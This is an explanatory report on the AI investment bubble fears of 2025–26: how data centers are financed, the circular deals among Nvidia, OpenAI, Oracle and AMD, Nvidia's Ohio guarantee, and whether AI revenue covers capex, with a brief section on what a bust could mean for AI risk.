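# The AI bubble fears of 2025 and what a bust would mean for AI risk

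## What an AI bust would be, and how the build-out is paid for

Artificial intelligence costs more to build than it currently earns, and during 2025 investors, central banks and some of the industry's own executives began to warn of a bubble. Most of the debate since then has been about whose shares would fall, which lenders would take losses and whether a recession would follow. People who fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm also ask whether the world would be safer from AI if its funding dried up. They give opposite answers, partly because "bust" can mean several events that need not happen together, and partly because a bust would reach some companies long before others, depending on how the build-out is financed.

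### Who pays whom

People pay for chatbot subscriptions, and businesses pay when their software uses a model. That money goes to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers spend heavily on compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run a model, and many of them rent it from two kinds of company. Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies that build data centers, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet; most counts also include Meta. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger firms that rent out AI chips and fund themselves mostly with debt. Both kinds buy chips, above all from Nvidia, and pay for buildings, cooling and power.

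The Bank of England staff analysis *All chips in!* (2025) calls this chain the "AI stack". The expected earnings of every firm in it depend on the future progress and adoption of AI, so disappointment among customers would affect the whole chain, up to the orders for chips.

Customers do not yet pay enough to cover the construction. Until recently the hyperscalers mostly made up the difference from the profits of older businesses such as advertising, software and online shopping. Their capital expenditure, or capex (money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips in them), has grown nearly as large as those profits. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its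 capex, was $62 billion over the preceding twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. In the quarter itself, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow.

A company short of cash can sell new shares. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, the central banks' own bank), explains that this is a poor way to fund data centers because AI share prices are volatile, companies can sell only during short periods, and every new share dilutes the existing owners. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they do sell shares, and chipmakers and cloud companies are among the biggest buyers, as *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out. Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys the supplier's products. The 2025 deals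 among Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle and AMD made the term famous.

The remaining source of money is borrowing. Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most with terms of over five years, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). They and the smaller builders also used private credit, meaning loans from specialized funds instead of banks. The fund and the borrower negotiate terms directly, and the fund usually keeps the loan until it falls due. Aldasoro and colleagues put these funds' outstanding loans to AI companies at over $200 billion, up from almost nothing.

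Some of the borrowing does not appear among the hyperscalers' own debts. The standard example is Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a separate company for the project, which raised $27 billion in loans from private credit funds and $3 billion in equity from Blue Owl, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* In this kind of arrangement, the separate company borrows the money and builds and owns the data center. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and its rent repays the lenders. This spreads a large upfront expense over many years. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of this project and of another in Texas, and begins paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. The BIS calls the result "shadow borrowing" because it works like debt, however it is labeled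 in the accounts. According to The Next Web (2026), the BIS added in June 2026 that leases of this type often contain exit clauses, that companies disclose the terms poorly, and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

Outside investors and lenders provide roughly 40% to 50% of the money for the build-out, and they could decide next year to stop. Bank of England staff cite a Morgan Stanley forecast of $2.9 trillion in AI infrastructure spending between 2025 and 2028, with $1.5 trillion of it from external capital, including $800 billion from private credit. *The economics of the AI boom* gives a rougher estimate for 2026 alone, in which the companies' own cash covers about 60% of $786 billion in spending, bonds cover 22%, and private credit and separate vehicles cover the other 18%.

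### Overpriced and important at once

A bubble is a period in which prices are higher than future earnings justify. Bubbles are hard to identify at the time because future earnings are uncertain. According to Bank of England staff, in October 2025 the median AI share cost 31 times the profit expected over the next twelve months, compared with 19 times for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors who pay 31 times expected profit are paying for growth. The price is fair if that growth arrives, but if buyers lose faith in it and will pay only 19 times, the share price falls by almost two-fifths even though the company's earnings have not changed.

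Lenders and shareholders disagreed about the prospects of AI companies. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate and other borrowers 6.1, as if AI companies had ordinary risks and prospects, while share prices implied extraordinary prospects. They conclude that either lenders were underestimating the risks or shareholders were overestimating the profits.

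AI could be in a bubble and still be an important technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told journalists in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Transformer's *Bubbles can still change the world*, a newsletter article about his remarks, distinguishes manias for useless things, such as seventeenth-century tulips, from the bubbles in canals, railways and the early internet, which ruined many investors but still changed the world.

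One explanation for the second kind comes from a BIS economist, Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, who modeled the build-out as a contest in which companies chasing a few dominant positions invest too much, according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. In an invented example, five companies each spend $18 billion pursuing a market they expect to yield $100 billion, but it yields $60 billion. Together they lose $30 billion even though the technology produced $60 billion of value, and the companies that fail to win any of the market lose everything they spent.

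Share prices can even fall because AI has improved. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a reasoning model that challenged the assumption that AI needs ever more computing power, and shares in many companies lower down the AI stack, such as chipmakers, dropped. The drop hurt investors in chips, but it gave people worried about AI risk little reason to think that progress was slowing.

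### Price fall, funding squeeze, spending cut

An AI bust can be split into three stages. In a price fall, AI shares and bonds lose much of their value. In a funding squeeze, AI companies can raise money only on much worse terms, or not at all. In a spending cut, companies buy and use less compute than they had planned, and only this stage changes how much compute anyone has for training the next model.

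The BIS described the whole sequence in its June 2026 annual report. It said that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and turn the boom into a long investment bust. Each step can happen without leading to the next.

A fall in a company's share price does not directly reduce the cash it has for construction. When one investor sells Alphabet shares to another at a lower price, Alphabet's bank balance stays the same. The fall hurts the company if it needs to sell new shares, if it pays its staff in shares, or if lenders become less willing to lend. During the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value on October 30 alone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Yet Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had each signaled that same week that they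 would keep spending heavily on data centers and chips (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*).

Fitzgerald compares the companies' spending plans for 2026. In January the four largest spenders planned at least $640 billion in total, in July $720–745 billion, and in October $720–740 billion. The small October reduction came from Microsoft, which attributed it to other firms delivering capacity late, not to a shortage of money. Amazon and Alphabet both said they would spend considerably more in 2027. Contracts will also support spending for a while, and Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Spending guidance is only a statement of intent, which a company can revise the next quarter.

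The funding squeeze was real by then, but very uneven. A bond's spread is the extra yearly interest that investors demand over a safe benchmark, and a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. A Reuters analysis of 110 bonds, summarized in early December by The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026), found that spreads on bonds from data-center projects widened by a median of 118 basis points over three months. The figure was 178 for Oracle, whose debts are large relative to the cash it generates, and 15 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. On $10 billion of new borrowing, these increases would add roughly $178 million a year in interest for Oracle and $15 million for any of the others, which is a negligible amount for Microsoft.

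CoreWeave was in a different position. Phillips and Peck (2026) reported in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that its bonds fell in mid-October until they yielded more than 15%. A company that must keep refinancing at such rates is in trouble whatever its customers think of its chips. Phillips and Peck could not attribute the day's selling to a single cause, but noted that high inflation figures had just pushed up interest rates on government debt. Such increases can make borrowing more expensive for AI companies even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

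A financial squeeze on one company also does not mean the whole industry is cutting spending. If a neocloud fails, its data centers and their chips remain, and a richer firm may take them over.

### A sector bust or an economy-wide crash

Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, also distinguishes a bubble that bursts inside the AI industry from a crash that drags down the whole economy. In a sector bust, hyperscalers would find borrowing harder, halt construction, lay off staff and trim research, and some neoclouds and builders would fail. This would resemble the dot-com bust, in which the Nasdaq index lost 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs. The wider crash would resemble 2008, when nearly nine million Americans lost their jobs and household wealth shrank by 26%.

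Ramzanali thinks an AI bust could spread to the rest of the economy for three reasons. Seven technology companies make up about 35% of the American stock market. The large AI, cloud and chip firms own pieces of one another, so trouble at one can spread to the others. And private credit funds lend money that belongs to pension plans, life insurers and retirement savers. Heavy losses there could lead lenders to pull back from businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

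Aldasoro and colleagues were less worried in January 2026. They put spending on data centers and chip factories at about 1% of US output in mid-2025, half the size of the dot-com rise in technology investment, and found that AI loans made up only about 5% of the average private credit fund's lending. Capex has jumped since, so those proportions understate current levels. Their historical comparison also gives reason for concern, because the dot-com boom was small relative to the economy, yet the slowdown after it was the worst of those they compared. The United States went into recession in 2001, so the dot-com bust, which Ramzanali uses as the model of a contained bust, was only partly contained. The limited evidence from autumn 2026 points to a problem within the AI sector. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reports that in September buyers of highly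 rated bonds were wary of AI companies but bid eagerly for the debt of banks and industrial firms.

### Why AI risk depends on the money

In this report, AI risk means severe harm from advanced AI, mainly through loss of control or catastrophic misuse. In loss of control, AI systems pursue ends that their makers did not intend, and people cannot correct or stop them. In catastrophic misuse, people use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or attacking a country's critical computer systems. Safety work is the research, testing and policy work meant to prevent such harm, both inside and outside AI companies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) warns that AI share prices depend on uncertain earnings and continued access to financing. It also warns that frontier models' growing skill at exploiting software flaws has raised the risk of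 cyberattacks on the financial system. The pace of AI progress depends on money because better models have so far needed more compute, and the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to figures the Bank's staff cited in 2025. Money also affects the politics of AI, since a government that counts on AI investment for economic growth has a reason to hesitate before restraining AI.

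People draw conflicting conclusions from these facts. Some hold that a bust would slow dangerous progress because developers could afford less compute. Others expect it to reduce funding for safety work, which relies on companies and donors that the boom has made rich. Some worry that the public would take the losses as proof that AI had been hype and stop listening to warnings about it. Some claim that dependence on AI spending now holds back safety rules in the United States, and that a crash would give legislators a chance to write stronger ones. Others care most about which developers would survive, since those that outlast a funding shortage may not be the careful ones.

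## The circular deals among Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle and AMD

In the circular deals of 2025, AI developers stood to receive some of the money for chips from the companies supplying them. Critics concluded that the suppliers were funding demand for their own products. The suppliers answered that they were helping good customers who were growing faster than they could borrow. Both sides tend to quote very large totals that combine signed contracts with sums nobody had promised to pay.

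### What the companies signed

Companies measure these deals by how much electrical power the data centers can draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt would supply roughly 750,000 American homes, according to Rooprai and Bautzer in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*.

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The letter did not oblige Nvidia to invest anything, and Nvidia soon cautioned that the deal might never become final, as Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA Says There's No Guarantee OpenAI Will Proceed*. In December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, acknowledged that the companies still had not signed, according to Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed* (2025). In February 2026 OpenAI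 announced a smaller Nvidia investment of $30 billion, as part of a larger funding round. Meanwhile, the planned deployment of Nvidia systems grew. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an August 2026 Nvidia post, put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts through 2030, though the planned commitments were not yet orders.

Two weeks after the Nvidia announcement, OpenAI reached a deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025) describes both deals. OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, beginning with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now, for up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company. The companies did sign this agreement, but OpenAI earns the right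 to buy the shares only as the chips arrive. Even on the original schedule, most of the chips were due to be deployed after 2026.

The largest of these deals is OpenAI's 2025 agreement to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, several times what OpenAI was earning when it signed. The contract binds OpenAI to pay, but Oracle can collect only what OpenAI can afford, and OpenAI's ability to pay remains mostly untested. Oracle also has to build the data centers before it can collect most of the money. It is building them largely with borrowed funds, and borrowing became more expensive for it in autumn 2026.

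The neocloud CoreWeave signed three contracts with OpenAI in 2025 worth up to $22.4 billion in total. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, reported that Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave, was paying it $1.3 billion over four years for cloud computing, and had promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of any capacity CoreWeave could not sell. CoreWeave had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia chips for about $7.5 billion. Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity runs through 2032, but CoreWeave's bonds still fell to distressed prices in October 2026, as Minevich (2026) pointed out in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*.

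In November 2025, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia systems, although the two investors had named only maximum amounts. If both invested the maximum, their money would equal half of Anthropic's purchase. By November 2026, Nvidia held stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*.

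### One dollar round the loop

Suppose Nvidia buys $1 of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends that dollar on Nvidia chips. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75%, so a dollar of sales cost it about 25 cents to produce. Leaving out tax and overheads, Nvidia's position changes like this:

| Step | Nvidia's cash | Value of its shares in the developer | Nvidia's profit so far |
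| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the deal | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Nvidia buys the shares | $0 | $1.00 | $0 |
| The developer buys chips | $0.75 | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| The developer fails | $0.75 | $0 | –$0.25 |

Buying the shares does not reduce Nvidia's profit, because Nvidia is swapping cash for an asset. Selling the chips adds $1 to revenue and 75 cents to profit. Nvidia has then, in effect, paid 25 cents for shares that it values at $1. If the developer later fails, the $1 write-off wipes out the 75 cents of profit and leaves Nvidia with a 25-cent loss.

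The table leaves out the order that the developer would have placed next year, which is also lost, along with its 75 cents of profit. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed" for this reason. When AI spending falters, Nvidia sells fewer chips and its shares in its customers lose value at the same time.

Real deals usually involve other people's money as well. New Street Research estimated, in figures cited by Kahn, that every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would bring Nvidia $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. Nvidia's cash would cover less than a third of that, and OpenAI would have to find the other $25 billion from customers, investors or lenders. This outside money makes the deal more attractive to Nvidia while it lasts. But if OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose more from the missing orders than from its investment.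 At a 75% margin, $35 billion of sales yields about $26 billion in gross profit, compared with the $10 billion Nvidia would lose on its shares.

A cloud company also often stands between Nvidia and OpenAI. OpenAI rents computing from Oracle or CoreWeave, which has already bought the chips from Nvidia with borrowed money. If OpenAI stops paying rent, Nvidia keeps the money from the chip sale, and the cloud company and its lenders take the first loss. Nvidia can also be the cloud company's customer. The neocloud Lambda borrowed money to buy Nvidia chips, pledged the chips as security for the loan, and then rented 18,000 of them back to Nvidia under deals worth $1.5 billion, according to Kahn.

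Nvidia's stakes in other companies grew quickly in 2026. Osmonbekov reported that it spent $58.1 billion on shares in the nine months to late October, nearly twelve times as much as in the same months of 2025. At the end of July it held $99 billion of such investments and had committed to $25 billion more. Rising prices for these holdings also raised its reported profits. In the first half of its fiscal year, gains on shares made up $23.7 billion of the $141.4 billion that Nvidia earned before tax, and most of those gains were unrealized. In the following quarter the net gain shrank to $1.8 billion.

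Nvidia could survive the loss of all its investments in other companies. It earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to its results, so writing off the $99 billion would wipe out about one and a half quarters of profit at that rate. A long fall in chip orders would hurt much more, because data centers supply about 93% of its revenue. Nvidia would also still have obligations to its own suppliers. These commitments, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of the agreements before it places firm orders. Discussions of circular financing rarely mention these commitments, though they are nearly four times the size of Nvidia's investments in other companies.

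### AMD paid in shares

Nvidia pays cash for a stake in OpenAI, its customer, while AMD gives OpenAI warrants to buy a stake in AMD. OpenAI can buy the AMD shares for one cent each, so the warrants amount to a large discount on the chips, given in shares instead of through a lower price.

OpenAI's warrants become usable in blocks as it deploys AMD's chips and as AMD's share price passes a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. It could sell the shares to help pay for the chips. The money would then come from stock market investors, and AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost because they would own a smaller part of the company.

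If OpenAI failed halfway through, AMD would lose the remaining orders, but it would have no investment in OpenAI to write off and would not owe OpenAI the unearned shares. This protects AMD better than Nvidia's approach protects Nvidia. It gives OpenAI less protection, because a fall in AMD's share price could keep OpenAI from reaching the targets and would reduce the value of any shares it had already earned. That would contribute directly to a funding squeeze, making the warrants least useful when OpenAI needed cash.

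### The Ohio guarantee

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion connected with a data-center campus in Pike County, Ohio. As guarantor, Nvidia pays nothing at the start and may never pay. SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. The agreement covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option to support about 3.75 more.

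SB Energy needs lenders, but its tenant, OpenAI, lacks the credit rating to reassure them that it can pay for two decades. Kahn reported in 2025 that startups building data centers had often paid interest as high as 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft. At 15%, a $10 billion loan would cost $600 million to $900 million more in interest each year. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared Nvidia's backing to parents co-signing a mortgage.

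Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares the guarantee to one in car leasing, where someone promises that a returned car will still be worth a set amount. In Ohio, Nvidia becomes liable if OpenAI misses its lease payments or defaults because it is insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price, and then try to sell. Nvidia pays any difference between what SB Energy recovers and a guaranteed minimum value.

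In a hypothetical case, the minimum value for one part of the campus is $10 billion. If OpenAI stopped paying and a new tenant signed a lease worth $8 billion, Nvidia would owe $2 billion. If many data centers were empty and the best offer was $3 billion, Nvidia would owe $7 billion. The article's distinction between backing the buildings and backing OpenAI's rent is therefore smaller than it sounds, because missed rent triggers the payment and the value of the buildings determines its size. Nvidia's own description of the deal also includes "defined portions of lease and power payments".

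Several terms limit the danger. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases as data centers open, starting in 2028, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. It ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI must also repay whatever Nvidia pays out. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) objects that Nvidia would be seeking the money from a company that had just failed to pay its rent. The objection is fair if OpenAI is insolvent, but a company that is only temporarily short of cash might repay later.

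The more serious weakness, which State of AI also identifies, is that OpenAI would probably fail at a time when replacement tenants were scarce. Nvidia argues that any of its other customers could use the site because they all run the same chips and software. Replacing OpenAI would be easy if it failed because of its own mistakes and its rivals wanted the space, but hard if it failed because customers and investors had turned away from AI in general. Nobody has yet had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of this size, so the price can't be estimated from past deals.

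In return, the campus will use Nvidia's chips almost exclusively. Nvidia estimates in its post that each generation of chips there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At a 75% margin, one generation would yield a gross profit of $112 billion to $150 billion, more than the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantee. But OpenAI still has to find the money for those chips, since the guarantee covers only land, power and buildings.

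Investors seemed to care a great deal about the size of the guarantee. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% in intraday trading in July after reports that it might guarantee as much as $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Before Ohio, its guarantees for cloud companies' leases had totaled $3.5 billion. By the end of October, its credit guarantees of all kinds had reached $118 billion.

In August 2026 Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with large financial firms to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. The firms would provide the money and judge the risks themselves, but Nvidia said it might guarantee part of the value of particular projects.

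### The telecom precedent and the Enron comparison

Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers. The practice got its bad reputation from the telecom boom around 2000, when equipment makers such as Cisco, Lucent and Nortel lent young telecom companies money to buy equipment from them. Just before the bust, according to Kahn, Cisco and Nortel had extended credit worth more than 10% of their annual revenue, and the five largest equipment makers had lent the equivalent of 123% of their combined earnings. The industry had laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. When customers failed, the suppliers lost both the loans and the orders, and networking equipment businesses lost more than 90% of their value over the following decade.

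By a crude version of the same measure, Nvidia's exposure is no longer small. Its $118 billion of guarantees, its $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds and the $99 billion of investments it held in July total about $249 billion, compared with net income of $183 billion over the nine months to October. This comparison overstates the danger to Nvidia. The telecom suppliers had already paid out the money they lent, whereas most of Nvidia's guarantees do not take effect until 2028 and may never cost it anything. Some of its investments are in companies that are not customers, and it is far more profitable than those suppliers were. Still, the comparison gives a rough idea of how much Nvidia has at stake in its customers' success.

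Some telecom companies went further than lending. The fiber-optic company Global Crossing made deals in which it bought services from another company, which bought something of exactly equal value in return. Both could report more revenue without gaining a real customer. The AI deals of 2025 differ because OpenAI uses the chips or computing it receives.

The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, made the best-known attack on the AI deals in November 2025. He argued that real end demand was tiny and that suppliers were funding nearly all the customers. Critics also compared Nvidia with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after using separate entities to hide debts and inflate its profits. Nvidia told analysts in a memo that it did not use such entities to hide debt or inflate revenue, that its investments were small relative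 to sales, and that the companies it backed raised most of their money elsewhere. Burry, who is often wrongly credited with the Enron comparison, replied that Nvidia resembled Cisco, a company with real products and sales whose customers had built too much.

Nvidia is more like Cisco than Enron. Enron's investors did not know what it owed, whereas Nvidia has disclosed the Ohio guarantee, its cap and the events that would trigger it. Nvidia has not published the minimum values that would determine its likely losses, so outsiders can estimate its maximum loss more easily than its expected loss. That omission is a reason to be cautious about Nvidia's risk, but it is not evidence of fraud.

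In 2025 Nvidia could reasonably say that its investments were small relative to its sales, but by late 2026 that part of its reply no longer held. In the nine months to October 2025, it spent $4.95 billion on other companies' shares, about 3% of its revenue. In the same period a year later, it spent $58.1 billion, or 20% of its revenue, even though revenue had almost doubled.

### Who pays from outside

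In its own list of questions and answers, Nvidia also denied that the Ohio deal is circular financing: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is true as long as OpenAI can pay, but critics were asking why lenders would finance the campus at all, and Nvidia's guarantee is part of the reason. Nvidia's stronger argument is that frontier developers may have plenty of customers and fast-growing revenue but lack the long financial record that lenders want. A supplier that knows the business well can reasonably support them until they have one, and the guarantee's early end date is consistent with this argument.

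Danni Hewson, an analyst at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Rooprai and Bautzer that some companies were always going to finance one another because so few operate at this scale. Hewson also thought investors were right to worry, and that the real test was whether the investments would earn decent returns.

The demand for chips is real. Nvidia reported supply shortages in August 2026, while the telecom companies of 2001 had cable they could not use. But full use of the chips doesn't show that the demand can last without investors' money, because a developer can use any number of chips by training larger models or selling answers for less than they cost to produce, as long as investors cover the losses.

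Ordinary supplier finance would differ from a repeat of the telecom boom in the share of demand that outside customers pay for. For example, a hypothetical developer spends $50 billion a year on computing, with $30 billion coming from its customers, $12 billion from unrelated investors and $8 billion from its chip and cloud suppliers. Outside customers pay for 60%. If the suppliers stopped investing, the developer would have to replace 16% of its budget. If all investors stopped, including the suppliers, it would have to cut computing by 40%, however few of its deals were circular. Supplier finance is working as intended if the customers' share rises each year. If that share stays flat while the suppliers keep increasing their investment, the developer is becoming dependent on them.

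Nobody can calculate from Nvidia's accounts what share of its revenue depends on circular deals. If every dollar that Nvidia spent on shares in the first nine months of its 2027 fiscal year had come back as chip orders, those orders would account for 20% of its revenue. But the other 80% includes sales paid for with loans that Nvidia's backing made possible, and sales to cloud companies that bought chips because they had contracts with OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips, have also invested in developers that rent their computing. Nvidia estimated that one "AI research and deployment company", a description that fits OpenAI, contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, but it did not give the amount.

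In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center products and everyone else bought $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Sales to hyperscalers had risen by about 70% in a year, while sales to the second group, which includes neoclouds, ordinary businesses and governments, had nearly tripled. Nvidia's sales are therefore growing fastest in the group that contains the customers it most often supports. This is a reason to suspect that Nvidia depends on sales to customers it supports, but it isn't proof, because some of the group's buyers are businesses and governments that need no support.

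Nvidia's newer deals with neoclouds may provide a clearer measure. Under these agreements, a neocloud buys Nvidia's systems and Nvidia promises to rent whatever computing the neocloud cannot sell. At the end of July, Nvidia had made $36 billion of such promises, most of them lasting about six years. The total falls when outside customers take the capacity or when Nvidia uses it for its own research. Only a fall caused by outside customers would support Nvidia's side of the argument, and investors could tell which had happened only if Nvidia's accounts reported the two separately.

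## Data-center spending against AI revenue

In 2025, estimates of how much customers would have to spend on AI each year to pay for its data centers ranged from $160 billion to $2 trillion. Much of the gap comes from counting different amounts of construction, and much of the rest comes from different assumptions about how many years an AI chip keeps earning money.

### Capex and revenue in 2025 and 2026

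By Fitzgerald's figures, the four largest spenders put about $250 billion into capital expenditure in 2024, roughly a third of what they plan for 2026. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. For total data-center spending in 2025, $400 billion is a fair round number. The fund manager Harris Kupperman got it from industry insiders and reported it in *Global Crossing Is Reborn*, a post on the blog Kuppy's Korner.

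Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic is the clearest measure of what customers pay for AI, because neither company has another business. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025 and is expected to take in about $30 billion in 2026, according to figures from The Information quoted in Parekh's newsletter post *AI*. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the filing for Anthropic's planned share sale. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its total for 2026 will be about $50 billion.

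| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capex | about $400 billion | $720–740 billion planned |
| OpenAI's revenue | $13.1 billion | about $30 billion expected |
| Anthropic's revenue | $4.6 billion | about $50 billion if growth stops |
| Both developers' revenue per $100 of capex | about $4 | about $11 |

Revenue grew much faster than capex, yet the gap between them widened from about $380 billion to about $650 billion. Some gap is normal, since the companies will use the buildings and chips for years. The comparison is also rough. The capex figures include spending outside the cloud business, which accounted for only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026. The revenue figures leave out the AI that Google, Microsoft and others sell themselves.

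Headlines usually give annualized revenue, which scales up a few recent weeks to a full year. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of sales by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies its monthly subscription revenue by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. For a company growing this fast, the result is far more than it has ever earned in a year. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, and Sacra put its annualized revenue at the end of October at $80 billion. Comparing the $80 billion with a year of capex assumes that October's sales will last for twelve months.

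Adding up revenue along the AI stack also counts some of the same money twice. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $58 of it to a cloud company. The two companies report $158 of revenue between them, though the customer paid only $100. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), but adding that to Anthropic's revenue would double-count some of it, because Google is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing. With circular financing, the cloud company's revenue may have come from investors instead of from customers who wanted to use AI.

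The two developers also count sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales through Microsoft. According to a source in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6–10%. If so, the accounting difference explains little of Anthropic's lead.

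### Why the break-even estimates disagree

In August 2025, Kupperman started from the $400 billion of data-center spending for 2025 and assumed that the data centers would last ten years on average, so they would depreciate by $40 billion a year. He guessed that AI companies would eventually keep 25 cents of each dollar of revenue after running costs but before depreciation. Covering the depreciation would then take $160 billion of revenue a year. A 20% return on the $400 billion would require another $80 billion of profit, raising the revenue needed to $480 billion. Kupperman put AI revenue at the time at $15–20 billion.

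Ten years was too long even by Kupperman's own breakdown of the costs. He put 25% of the money into land and buildings that last 30 years, 40% into power, cooling and similar equipment that lasts ten, and 35% into chips that last three to five. If the chips last four years, the data centers lose about $54 billion in value a year, which raises the revenue needed to about $217 billion.

After talking to more than two dozen people in the business, Kupperman decided that his earlier estimate had been far too generous. In *An AI Addendum*, published on Kuppy's Korner, he cut the expected life of the entire data center to between three and five years and raised the break-even revenue to $320–480 billion. The $320 billion that people usually quote is the bottom of that range, and it is based on the building being worthless after five years along with the chips. That seems too harsh, since Alphabet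 expects its data centers to last between seven and 40 years.

J.P. Morgan's figure covers much more construction. In November 2025, its researchers estimated that a build-out they expected to exceed $5 trillion over five years would need $650 billion of revenue a year to return 10%. J.P. Morgan Asset Management repeated the estimate in January 2026 and converted it to $35 a month from every iPhone user. The estimate is low for the amount invested, because 10% of $5 trillion is $500 billion, which would leave only $150 billion a year to run the data centers and replace the chips. Kupperman's first method, applied to $5 trillion, would require $2 trillion a year just to break even. J.P. Morgan has since raised its spending estimate to $5.5 trillion through 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

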